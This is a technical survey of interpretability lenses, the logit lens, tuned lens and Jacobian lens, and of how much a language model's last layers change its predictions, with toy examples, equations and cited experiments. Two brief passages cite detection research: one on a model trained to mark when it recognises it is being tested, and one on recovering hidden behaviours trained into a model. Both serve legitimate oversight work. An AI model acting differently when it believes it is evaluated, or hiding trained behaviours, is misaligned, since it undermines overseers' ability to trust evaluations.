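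The predictable part is harder to interpret. Suppose the last layers of the three-token model do the same thing to every input. The table shows three possibilities, all of which end in the vector (2, 3, 0).

| What the last layers always do | Earlier vector | Logit lens for A, B, C | Tuned lens and output for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the third entry into the second | (2, 0, 3) | 56.7%, 21.7%, 21.7% | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |
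| Add 2 to the second entry | (2, 1, 0) | 59.8%, 27.5%, 12.7% | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |
| Add the first entry to the second | (2, 1, 0) | 59.8%, 27.5%, 12.7% | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |

Moving the third entry changes only the encoding, because the evidence for B was already there. Adding 2 to the second entry changes the prediction itself, favouring B whatever the text is, as a model might favour a very common word. Adding the first entry to the second also changes the prediction, because it turns evidence for A into evidence for B. A translator can reproduce all three changes exactly, so in every row the tuned lens puts B ahead before the last layers have run, the predictable part is the whole correction, and the remainder is zero.

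A consistent change in confidence can disappear in the same way. If the last layers always add the same vector in a direction that the unembedding doesn't map to the logits, $b_\ell$ can contain that vector. Adding $b_\ell$ then lengthens the residual vector and shrinks the logits, just as the last layers would.

A tuned lens can therefore hide a final-layer correction completely if the correction is regular enough. Its readings would hardly change over the last layers, but this would show only that the effect of those layers was predictable from the earlier vector, not that the layers do nothing.

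The remainder can be nonzero even for inputs to which the last layers added nothing. Suppose that the last layers add 2 to the second entry only if B occurred earlier in the text, that B occurred for half of the inputs with the vector (2, 1, 0), and that nothing at this position shows which half. The output is 33.3%, 53.9% and 12.8% when B occurred, and 59.8%, 27.5% and 12.7% when it didn't. The lens gets the same vector both times, so its best single reading is close to the average, at 46.5%, 40.7% and 12.8%, which leaves a remainder in both cases.

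Averaging also makes the lens less confident. The entropy of its reading is 0.99 nats, while the entropies of the two outputs average 0.94. The output should therefore be somewhat more confident than a tuned-lens reading, even if no layer is specialized for raising confidence.

### Does the translator do the model's work?

A trained probe may compute an answer that the model hasn't computed. Belrose and colleagues reply that they train their translators to match the model's output without using the correct answers, so training doesn't reward the translators for learning anything the model hasn't learned.

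A probe in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* shows why the difference matters. Billa trained a small MLP on the right answers at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the MLP gave the next item for most prompts from layer 1 onwards, while the logit lens did not reach 10% until layer 19. Billa attributes the gap to a non-linear encoding, partly because tuned lenses made the answers readable only 2 to 5 layers earlier than the logit lens did. But because the MLP was trained on the right answers, it could also have learned that Thursday comes after Wednesday, rather than decoding an answer already present in the layer.

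Distillation, or training on another model's output, guards against adding knowledge that the model lacks, but not against adding the model's own knowledge too early. The translator is trained to match the last layer's output, so training rewards it for supplying whatever the later layers are about to compute, provided a single matrix can do it. Before the first layer, the residual vector contains little more than the current token. A matrix can still map "United" toward "States", and the lens would then give a sensible prediction before any layer had run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises a similar concern and cites a 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, in which the tuned lens skipped intermediate computation more than the logit lens did.

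An example in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell a change of coordinates from a change of prediction. In the example, the model goes from "best of times" to "worst". With the plain lens, the components that promote "worst" are visible only at layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, an MLP unit at layer 3 already promotes "worst", and another at layer 5 reads as "opposite". The paper interprets these as steps in the model's own computation that the plain lens can't decode. But the layer 3 reading would look the same if the unit wrote something that usually leads to "worst" and the translator turned it into "worst". The "opposite" reading is more convincing, because the model doesn't output that word and training is unlikely to have taught the translator to add it.

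But the translators don't always reproduce the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the prompt contains examples with wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the tuned-lens readings peaks at an early layer and falls to chance by the final one. The translators are affine maps trained on ordinary text, and they don't predict this fall from the early layers, so it is probably a real change of prediction, with the later layers following the wrong labels.

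*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports something similar for sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process for which the true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned-lens readings from intermediate layers came closer to those probabilities than the model's output did. The later layers may have made a good prediction worse, or the lens may have averaged out some of the output's errors, since it averages over whatever it can't predict.

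### Linear shortcuts between layers

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a related method at about the same time. For any two layers $\ell < \ell'$, they fit a matrix by linear regression so that it minimises

$$\sum \lVert A h^{\ell} - h^{\ell'} \rVert^2$$

over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. There is no constant term, and the loss doesn't involve the vocabulary. Regression gives weight to every entry that varies a lot, including entries that barely affect the logits. The tuned lens's loss counts only errors that change the output distribution.

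Yom Din and colleagues tested the shortcuts on the largest GPT-2, where the plain lens works comparatively well. They used a fixed matrix to map a layer's hidden state straight to the final layer, then compared the resulting top token with the model's own. In the early layers, the two matched at 28 to 45% of positions. Up to layer 44 of 48, the shortcut beat the plain lens by more than 20 percentage points. So even near the end of GPT-2, one fixed matrix corrects many of the cases where the plain lens gives a different top token from the model's output.

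BERT, a model that fills in masked words, showed a larger gap. In its first ten layers, the plain reading almost never matched the output, while the shortcut matched it 8% to 52% of the time, depending on the layer and on how many top tokens counted as a match. Yom Din and colleagues conclude that both models often predict the final output in early layers. This conclusion calls for the same caution as an early tuned-lens reading, because the regression also learns regular changes of prediction.

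They also replaced one type of component at a time with linear maps that use only the current position. Replacing attention reduced precision the least, even though only attention brings in information from other positions. This is weak evidence that much of the remainder on ordinary text comes from non-linear processing of the current position's vector.

*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) replaces the shortcut's full matrix with two narrow ones. The first compresses the vector to 1% of its length, so 1,600 entries become 16, and the second expands the result to full length. Together the two matrices have 2% as many parameters as the full matrix.

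### What the translators miss

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used a tuned lens to correct the scores of single attention heads. They were looking for heads that find an answer in a long text when the answer's wording doesn't appear there. Their basic score is the dot product of a head's output $o$ with the answer's row $w_y$ of the unembedding, which is direct logit attribution without the normalisation scale. The corrected score first passes the head's output through the translator's matrix:

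$$w_y \cdot o \quad\longrightarrow\quad w_y \cdot A_\ell\, o$$

The constant $b_\ell$ drops out because the comparison is between what a head writes from the relevant passage and what it writes from the rest of the text.

The basic score leaves out the final normalisation, later attention heads that amplify or cancel the output, and later MLPs that turn it into evidence for the answer. Gema and colleagues argue that the translator can account for the normalisation and the attention heads but not the non-linear computation in the MLPs. Even for attention, the correction can only be an average, because $A_\ell$ is fixed while attention weights change with every input. The matrix also reflects correlations between whole residual vectors and outputs, so a head may score highly for writing in a direction that usually accompanies the answer but doesn't cause it.

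On Gemma-3-27B, both scores place most of the important heads in layers 35 to 60, and the corrected score adds two heads in layer 11. Gema and colleagues then disabled the top-ranked heads under each score. Disabling many heads damaged retrieval more under the corrected ranking, but disabling only a few did more damage under the basic one. Correcting for the average effect of later layers therefore did not reliably improve the ranking.

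They also tested heads by activation patching, which copies one head's output from a run with the relevant passage into a run without it, then runs the model's actual later layers on the result. The basic score and patching shared only two of their top ten heads on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B, although both tended to rank heads in the upper layers higher. Patching is also an imperfect standard, because it can miss a head when other heads duplicate its effect.

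Tuned-lens readings can also retain details of the input that are missing from the final answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to vision-language models and asked whether a particular object was present. They trained linear classifiers to recover details of the image from the residual vectors, from the tuned-lens logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the final logits. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes.

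| Source of the information | Accuracy on the object's colour (chance is 12%) | Average error in the number of other objects (baseline is 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vector at the best layer | 85% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens logits of "yes" and "no" at every layer | 62% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "yes" and "no" | 14% | 1.78 |
| As many final logits as there are tuned-lens logits | 85% | 1.27 |

The tuned lens's "yes" and "no" logits show far more about colour than the final ones, so the lens does not merely reproduce the output at every layer. The difference between its logits and the final ones must vary with details of the image. The later layers may have removed those details from the scores for "yes" and "no", or the translator's errors may differ from colour to colour, but the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

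The final logits still carry the colour, in the scores of tokens other than the two answers. The comparison uses as many final logits as there are tuned-lens readings (66 to 82, depending on the model). In Qwen3-VL-8B, these logits reveal the colour as well as the best residual vector does.

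## What does the Jacobian lens show about the last layers?

The Jacobian lens computes its map from the network's derivatives, whereas the tuned lens learns its map by training on the model's output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They built it to find words that a model is ready to output at some point, including words that it never outputs, so it is a poor measure of final-layer corrections. Its readings also change abruptly near the end of the network, which is easy to mistake for a late change of prediction.

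### An average derivative

A small change to the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final residual vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one entry of a final vector per unit of change in one entry of the earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues average it:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

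The average covers every source position $t$, the same position and all later ones as $t'$, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from text like the model's pretraining data. The usual output step then turns the mapped vector into scores:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell\, h)$$

According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), computing the Jacobian lens takes, for each prompt, one forward pass and as many backward passes as the residual vector has entries. After that, the lens uses one matrix for every input at a given layer. Unlike the tuned lens, it has no constant term and no training loss.

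The Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens when $J_\ell$ is the identity. This happens at the last layer, where the vector is differentiated with respect to itself and no layers remain to carry its influence to later positions. The derivatives for those positions are zero, so including them in the average shrinks the identity by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that the reference code sums over later positions instead of averaging, but this hardly matters for the same reason. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, whose statistics are atypical.

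### What a derivative leaves out

The three-token model shows how this lens differs from the tuned lens. The table covers the same three habits of the last layers as before and, for simplicity, assumes a text with only one position.

| What the last layers always do | Earlier vector | Jacobian lens for A, B, C | Output for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the third entry into the second | (2, 0, 3) | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |
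| Add 2 to the second entry | (2, 1, 0) | 59.8%, 27.5%, 12.7% | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |
| Add the first entry to the second | (2, 1, 0) | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% | 33.3%, 53.9%, 12.8% |

A tuned lens would match the output in all three rows. The Jacobian lens corrects the change of encoding in the first row. It leaves out the constant addition, because a constant has a derivative of zero, so in that row it gives the same reading as the plain logit lens. In the third row, the layers turned evidence for A into evidence for B, but the Jacobian lens treats this as another change of encoding. The derivative can therefore distinguish constant shifts from changes of encoding, but it can't distinguish a linear change of prediction from a rotation or a copy.

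The two kinds of map are closer relatives than they look. Suppose the earlier vectors follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and the later layers compute some function $f(h)$ of this position's vector alone. A result called Stein's lemma then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(h) - \bar f)(h - \mu)^\top\right]\Sigma^{-1}$$

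where $\bar f$ is the average of $f(h)$. The right-hand side is the slope of a linear regression from the earlier vector to the final one, which is almost what Yom Din and colleagues fitted in their shortcuts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a bridge of this type to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how non-linear layers and non-Gaussian vectors make the two diverge.

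The two lenses also differ in how they treat information that attention brings in from earlier positions. If that information correlates with the current vector, the tuned lens's regression attributes it to the current vector. The Jacobian lens's derivative measures only what would change if the current vector changed, which is why Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and their own lens causal. But the derivative is averaged over many texts, so it may not describe what a vector does in a particular text.

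### From noise to the next token

Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth from 0 to 100. The table shows how the Jacobian lens changes with depth and how it compares with the other two lenses.

| Depth | Top tokens in the Jacobian lens | Agreement with the other lenses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | Mostly noise | No two lenses agree |
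| About 38 to 58 | Concepts, many of which the logit lens misses | Top tokens still differ |
| About 62 to 92 | Concepts | The logit lens moves toward the Jacobian lens, and the tuned lens stays apart |
| Beyond 92 | The token the model is about to output | All three converge |

In one experiment, the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens's top token is "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. The researchers call these final layers the "motor" layers, by analogy with the nerve signals that drive a movement.

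Several statistics change near the same depths. The share of positions where the lens's top tokens include the model's prediction is near zero in the early layers, rises slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few. In the middle layers, the top token also tends to stay the same from one position to the next, as a topic would. This tendency falls back toward chance in the last layers, where the top token is more often specific to each position's next-token prediction.

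The boundary at 92 is rough. Only two of the 25 sampled layers lie beyond it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they placed it after looking at the data, have no principled definition of a motor representation, and sometimes see next-token predictions in the middle layers too. The method also produces part of the jump, because as $J_\ell$ approaches the identity, the lens must approach the logit lens, which equals the output at the last layer.

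The start of the middle band is also uncertain. The noise before depth 38 may mean that those layers contain nothing the model could output as words, or that the average derivative is unreliable so far from the output. A test that doesn't use the lens points to the same depth. The researchers fed the model a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers the residual vector changed smoothly with the blend, but from about depth 38 it stayed close to the vector for one country or the other. This suggests that the network does change there, but there is no comparable test for the boundary at 92.

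### Did the last layers change the prediction?

The switch from "orange" to "edly" doesn't mean that the model was going to output "orange" until the last layers stopped it. The lens gives a high score to anything that tends to make a word more likely now or later. Tuned-lens readings suggest that the next token is often predictable long before the switch. On a question where the model has to think of Mars to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens gives "red" from depth 38 onwards. (The tuned lens may be doing some of the model's work there, as in the earlier examples.)

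Sometimes a word that appears late in the lens was also computed late. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reaches the top of the lens's ranking at about depth 71, 42 about eight points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed this order by copying activations between runs and measuring the effect on the answer, and they found the same depths. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence of a late change in prediction than the lens reading alone.

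They also tested whether the words in the middle band are used to compute the answer. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the model's coordinates for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, so the vector for "spider" was not simply encoding the answer 8.

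Which of the three lenses does best depends on what they are used to predict. On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the Jacobian lens ranked that step higher than the other two lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets and large on four, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens is best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worst through most of the network, with a higher KL divergence from the output than the logit lens.

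Gurnee and colleagues consider that weakness a feature. This is fair for their purpose, since a lens that always showed the next token would hide the spider. But the weakness also means that we can't use the distance between the lens's readout and the model's output to measure how far the last layers moved the prediction.

The same comparison shows that the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Removing the lens's constant $b_\ell$ there makes its readings nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its better predictions come from adding the same vector to every input. This is evidence against treating an early tuned-lens prediction as something the model has already worked out.

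### Why the gap from the output is not a correction

*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to compare how models recognise danger, warns against reading the lens's probabilities as next-token predictions. They describe what the model could make available to say later. The final softmax makes them add up to one, but the lens isn't built so that "30%" means the model gives the word a 30% chance.

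Suppose, for example, that the last layers add nothing at the current position but copy its third entry into the second entry of the next position. For the vector (2, 0, 3) again, the output and the logit lens both give 56.7% for A and 21.7% each for B and C, so the final-layer correction is zero. If the Jacobian lens counts the two positions equally, it maps the vector to a multiple of (2, 3, 3) and gives 34.2%, 49.5% and 16.3%. B comes first because the vector makes B more likely at the next position. The Jacobian lens therefore differs greatly from the output even though the last layers changed nothing at the current position.

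The lens used on Sonnet 4.5 ignores the last layer. Its default version takes derivatives of the vector just before that layer, because including the layer sometimes added noise to the readings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the last layer may specialise in calibrating next-token predictions and contain less meaning, but this is a guess from experience with the readings, and not a measurement of what the layer does. Leaving out the last layer also limits what the main results can show, because this version, like the logit lens, treats the layer as if it added nothing.

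Several other versions of the Jacobian lens gave fairly consistent results. One uses only the effect on the current position, which makes it the closest to the logit lens, and another uses only the effect on later positions. A third holds the attention patterns fixed, so that a change in the vector can't alter where later heads attend. The results may be consistent because, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* argues, most of the measured influence falls on a few nearby positions.

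### A failed test on GPT-2

A self-described beginner in interpretability ported the Jacobian lens to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million) and compared it with the logit lens. The first measure was the rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. On GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and about 5 to 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median stayed between 1 and 43.

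On GPT-2 Medium, the beginner counted one win for the Jacobian lens in 23 layers, with a rank of 221 against 220 for the logit lens. The two ranks are practically equal, and because lower is better, the figures as published would make this a narrow loss for the Jacobian lens.

The port appears to be correct. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when its matrix was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched direct perturbations of the network to within one part in a million. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but refitting on 150 gave essentially the same result.

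This measure tests something the lens wasn't built to do, and its worse result agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found on Sonnet 4.5. The second measure, which scored the tokens at the next five positions, was closer to the lens's purpose. On GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats at each position. The gap was smaller at all five positions on GPT-2 Medium, with 5.0 nats at the nearest and 7.3 at the furthest, so the beginner was wrong to conclude that it widens with model size. The original comparison tested for an unspoken intermediate step, which neither of these measures does.

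The choice of positions for the fit also mattered a lot. Leaving out the first 16 positions of each sequence reduced the typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 reduced it to 408. The Jacobian lens still did worse than the plain lens everywhere, but its rank was still improving at the largest setting, so a better fit might narrow the gap. The plain lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The test is decent evidence that the Jacobian lens doesn't help to read next-token predictions from small GPT-2 models, but weak evidence about larger models.

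### How common tokens can win a ranking test

GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a learned bias, which the unembedding turns into a fixed bonus for each token. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, this bonus had a correlation of 0.656 with the log of the token's frequency. Both lenses include this bonus, so even a lens that recovered nothing from the vector would rank common tokens highly, and the right answer is often a common token.

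Subtracting the bonus worsened the first layer's median rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens, and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A random ordering of 50,257 tokens would put the right token at about rank 25,000, so without the bonus the Jacobian lens was worse than random at that layer. It still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Final-layer corrections don't include this bonus, because it cancels in the difference.

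The beginner then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each fitted matrix and set the rest to zero. The surviving entries belonged to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. This sparse lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers by ranking common tokens highly whatever the text was. Its top five tokens were always filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ever came first across the 60 prompts. Inspecting the top tokens or comparing the lens with a baseline that ranks tokens by the unigram distribution would reveal this problem.

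### Tests on larger open models

The middle band also appears in an open model, at least on a single prompt. *J-Space* (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24, then shifts to "legs" and "claws".

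Ni and Zou (2026) made a much more careful comparison in *Silent Dissent*. They gave models facts with an unstated link, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, and had three scripted peers insist on a wrong answer. When a model gave in, they looked for the original link (here, Spain) in the vector just before its answer. Their score is the share of cases where the link is among a lens's top 100 tokens, minus the same share for an unrelated entity. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before its test runs.

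| Model | Layers read (numbered from 0) | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens scored only 0.03. The other three results are less one-sided than they look. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou chose layers where the Jacobian lens had already done better than the logit lens on development data. The selection rule for Gemma didn't involve the logit lens, and the two lenses were about equal on Gemma when the model kept its answer.

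The comparison also depends on the cutoff at 100. Without it, the logit lens ranked the link above the unrelated entity about as strongly as the Jacobian lens did on Qwen3.6-27B, and slightly more strongly on Gemma. The logit lens still contained the information in those cases, but further down its list.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a certain symbol to its answer when it recognised a test, then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. None of 22 scores based on the Jacobian lens predicted it reliably. Neither did linear probes or a model trained to answer questions about activations, so the result is weak evidence of a problem specific to this lens.

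*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours coherent features, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe as directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. The lens might therefore miss a direction that promotes a word in one context and suppresses it in another, because the two effects can cancel in the average. In that case, a low score is not evidence that the model lacks the information.

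### Later versions of the lens

The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, is meant to reduce this averaging problem. It sorts a layer's vectors into eight clusters and averages the derivatives within each, which gives eight matrices. It then combines these matrices with weights that can be negative, so it can cancel a cluster whose readings make no sense. It also changes the backward pass to stop noise from building up through the normalisations and MLPs. *U-Space* (2026) mentions a related version, the R-Lens of Blank and colleagues, which changes only the backward pass and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

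Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lenses to find hidden behaviours trained into Qwen3.5-4B. They took the main directions in which training had changed the weights and converted each into a list of tokens. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave the word that revealed the behaviour a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. The Jacobian lens rarely helped when they combined results across layers, because it also promoted the same unrelated tokens at many layers. The J++-lens improved the combined result in all 12 settings.

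The J++-lens fits its weights to tasks with known intermediate steps, so unlike the original lens it needs labelled examples. Because the fit favours weights that show those steps, the lens's distance from the output is no better a measure of what the last layers change than the original's.

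## How much do the last layers change the prediction?

Researchers commonly estimate how much late layers change the prediction by counting how often the top token differs between a late layer and the output, measuring how far the whole distribution moves, or removing layers and testing how the model's performance changes. A layer can look important on one measure but not on another.

Measures of how much the last layer changes the prediction can disagree. If the logit lens gives two tokens 40% and 38% just before the last layer and the output swaps those probabilities, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.001 nats. If the last layer instead lowers the top token from 99% to 51% while the other tokens keep their relative shares, the top token stays the same, but the divergence is 1.57 nats, about 1,500 times larger. Entropy changes in the second case but not in the first,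 because swapping two probabilities doesn't affect it.

Deletion can disagree with both of the other measures. A layer may write to an entry that a later layer reads but the unembedding ignores. The lens then shows no change at that layer, but deleting the layer damages the output. The lens reading can also jump at a layer whose deletion does little harm, because later layers make up for the loss.

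Removing all the layers after some point, called early exit, gives exactly the logit-lens reading at that point, so it can't be an independent check on the lens. If the last layers only translate a finished answer into a readable form, the answer will seem to be missing with both methods.

### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. They compared the altered models with the intact ones on a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it ruined the predictions.

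In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. This would be expected if neighbouring layers depend little on each other, since both still write to the residual stream after a swap. But even if deleting a layer does little harm, the layer may still have done a lot, because other layers may duplicate its work. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections encourage this redundancy. Dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training, may add to it in GPT-2.

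Lad and colleagues found that swapping the last two layers was catastrophic for the Pythia models and left very high-entropy predictions, while the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. They also write that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model, without limiting this to Pythia. The claim about removal is hard to reconcile with Belrose and colleagues' finding that only the first layer of Pythia 6.9B was crucial.

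Swapping the last two layers is also a poor way to measure what the last layer normally does. The last layer receives a vector without the previous layer's addition, and the previous layer receives one that already includes the last layer's addition. MLP additions are largest near the end of these models, so the mismatch is probably worst there. The damage in Pythia shows that the order of the last two layers matters, but it doesn't measure how much the last layer changes an ordinary prediction.

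### Confidence near the end

In GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's small Phi models, logit-lens readings get little closer to the model's output in the first half of the network. Lad and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the readings and the output then falls steadily, including in the last tenth of the layers, where it falls faster in some Pythia models. In some Pythia models, the entropy of the readings also rises again in the final layers, so the prediction becomes less confident as it gets closer to the output. Lad and colleagues suggest that the last layers reduce overconfidence, partly through suppression neurons, which lower the logits of particular tokens.

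The late rise in entropy also appears in newer models. Curth and colleagues gave models short stories about a family and had them complete a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with the right relation. In every model, the lens put a very high probability on family words from a layer about two thirds of the way through. In the final layers of almost all the models, which included Phi-4, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, that probability dipped and the entropy rose. The researchers suggest that the final layers may be improving calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

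This rise isn't an artifact of the lens, because the lens's late readings are what the models would output after an early exit. Without their final layers, these models would be more confident on this kind of text. But the uncertainty may already have been present in the earlier vector, in a direction that has little effect on the logits when the unembedding is applied. Neither study disabled individual components to find which ones cause the rise, whereas Stolfo and colleagues ran this kind of test on entropy neurons.

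### What the second half of a network does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested late layers mostly on Llama 3.1 70B, using ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what every later layer $l$ added to the residual stream:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

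Here $\Delta_l$ is the layer's addition in the intact model and $\bar\Delta_l$ is its addition after the skip. The measure is the largest value over all positions and prompts, so a connection the model rarely uses still counts.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed what later layers added much less than skipping one in the first half. But the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the output. They then skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect there, apart from a few at the very top. Near the middle of the model, the logit lens's KL divergence from the output also begins to drop, and its top five tokens start to match the model's. They conclude that the second half refines the distribution for the current token and computes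 little that later tokens use.

The skipping experiments don't use a lens, so the difference between the two halves is real. It is less certain that the second half refines the prediction, because layers that only converted a finished prediction into the unembedding's format would also matter for the current token and have little effect on later ones.

The direction of the layers' additions also doesn't determine how much the prediction changes. Beyond the middle of the network, the additions tend to point the same way as the existing residual stream vector, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as strengthening features that are already there. But the final normalisation removes the vector's length, so only the part of an addition that points in a different direction can change the prediction. The additions are also small compared with the residual stream, except in the last few layers,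 where they grow again.

The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and weaker for Qwen 3. Unlike the other models, Qwen 3 32B seems to use all its layers and starts combining information across positions only around layer 40.

### Do harder questions need more layers?

If late layers build on earlier results, a problem with more steps should rely on them more. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later positions:

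$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. Each level had 20 examples.

Curth and colleagues controlled difficulty more tightly, using stories with chains of 2 to 10 family relations and 100 stories for each length. Every answer is a single token. In the largest models, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, logit-lens accuracy starts to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models show little difference.

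The lens is the same for short and long chains, so a uniform distortion can't explain the gap. But harder stories may produce weaker evidence for the right answer. With weaker evidence, the right answer needs more layers to rise above the other tokens, even if the model starts computing it at the same depth.

The researchers also ran a causal test. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model changed its answer. They then used activation patching, copying one vector at a time from the original run into the changed run. With $g$ as the logit of the original answer minus that of the new one, the recovery is

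$$\frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{changed}}}{g_{\text{original}} - g_{\text{changed}}}$$

A value of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the original logit gap. If copying the vector at the last position fully restores the gap, the information about the changed word has already reached that position.

For longer chains, information began to leave the changed word at an earlier layer. On average, it also reached the last position earlier in stories about brothers and sisters, but not in a second set with more varied relations. Each setting used at most 30 stories. This is moderate evidence that pretrained models spread the work on longer chains over more layers, mostly by starting earlier. The result doesn't directly contradict the depth score, because that score measures effects on later tokens and averages over whole answers.

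The lens and the causal test give different results after fine-tuning. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, some by updating every weight and others with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In the LoRA models, lens accuracy rose at similar depths for short and long chains, so the models seemed to use the same depth for both. But patching showed that they used more layers to combine information for longer chains.

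### The layer where a multiple-choice answer settles

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) looked for where a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is settled. They ranked the four option letters by their logit-lens scores at every layer, then found the layer where the model's eventual answer rose most in the ranking. They tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives their results for CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

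| Model | Layer of the jump | Average rank of the eventual answer, before and at that layer | Accuracy before the jump | Accuracy after the jump | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42, 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54, 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45, 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97, 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

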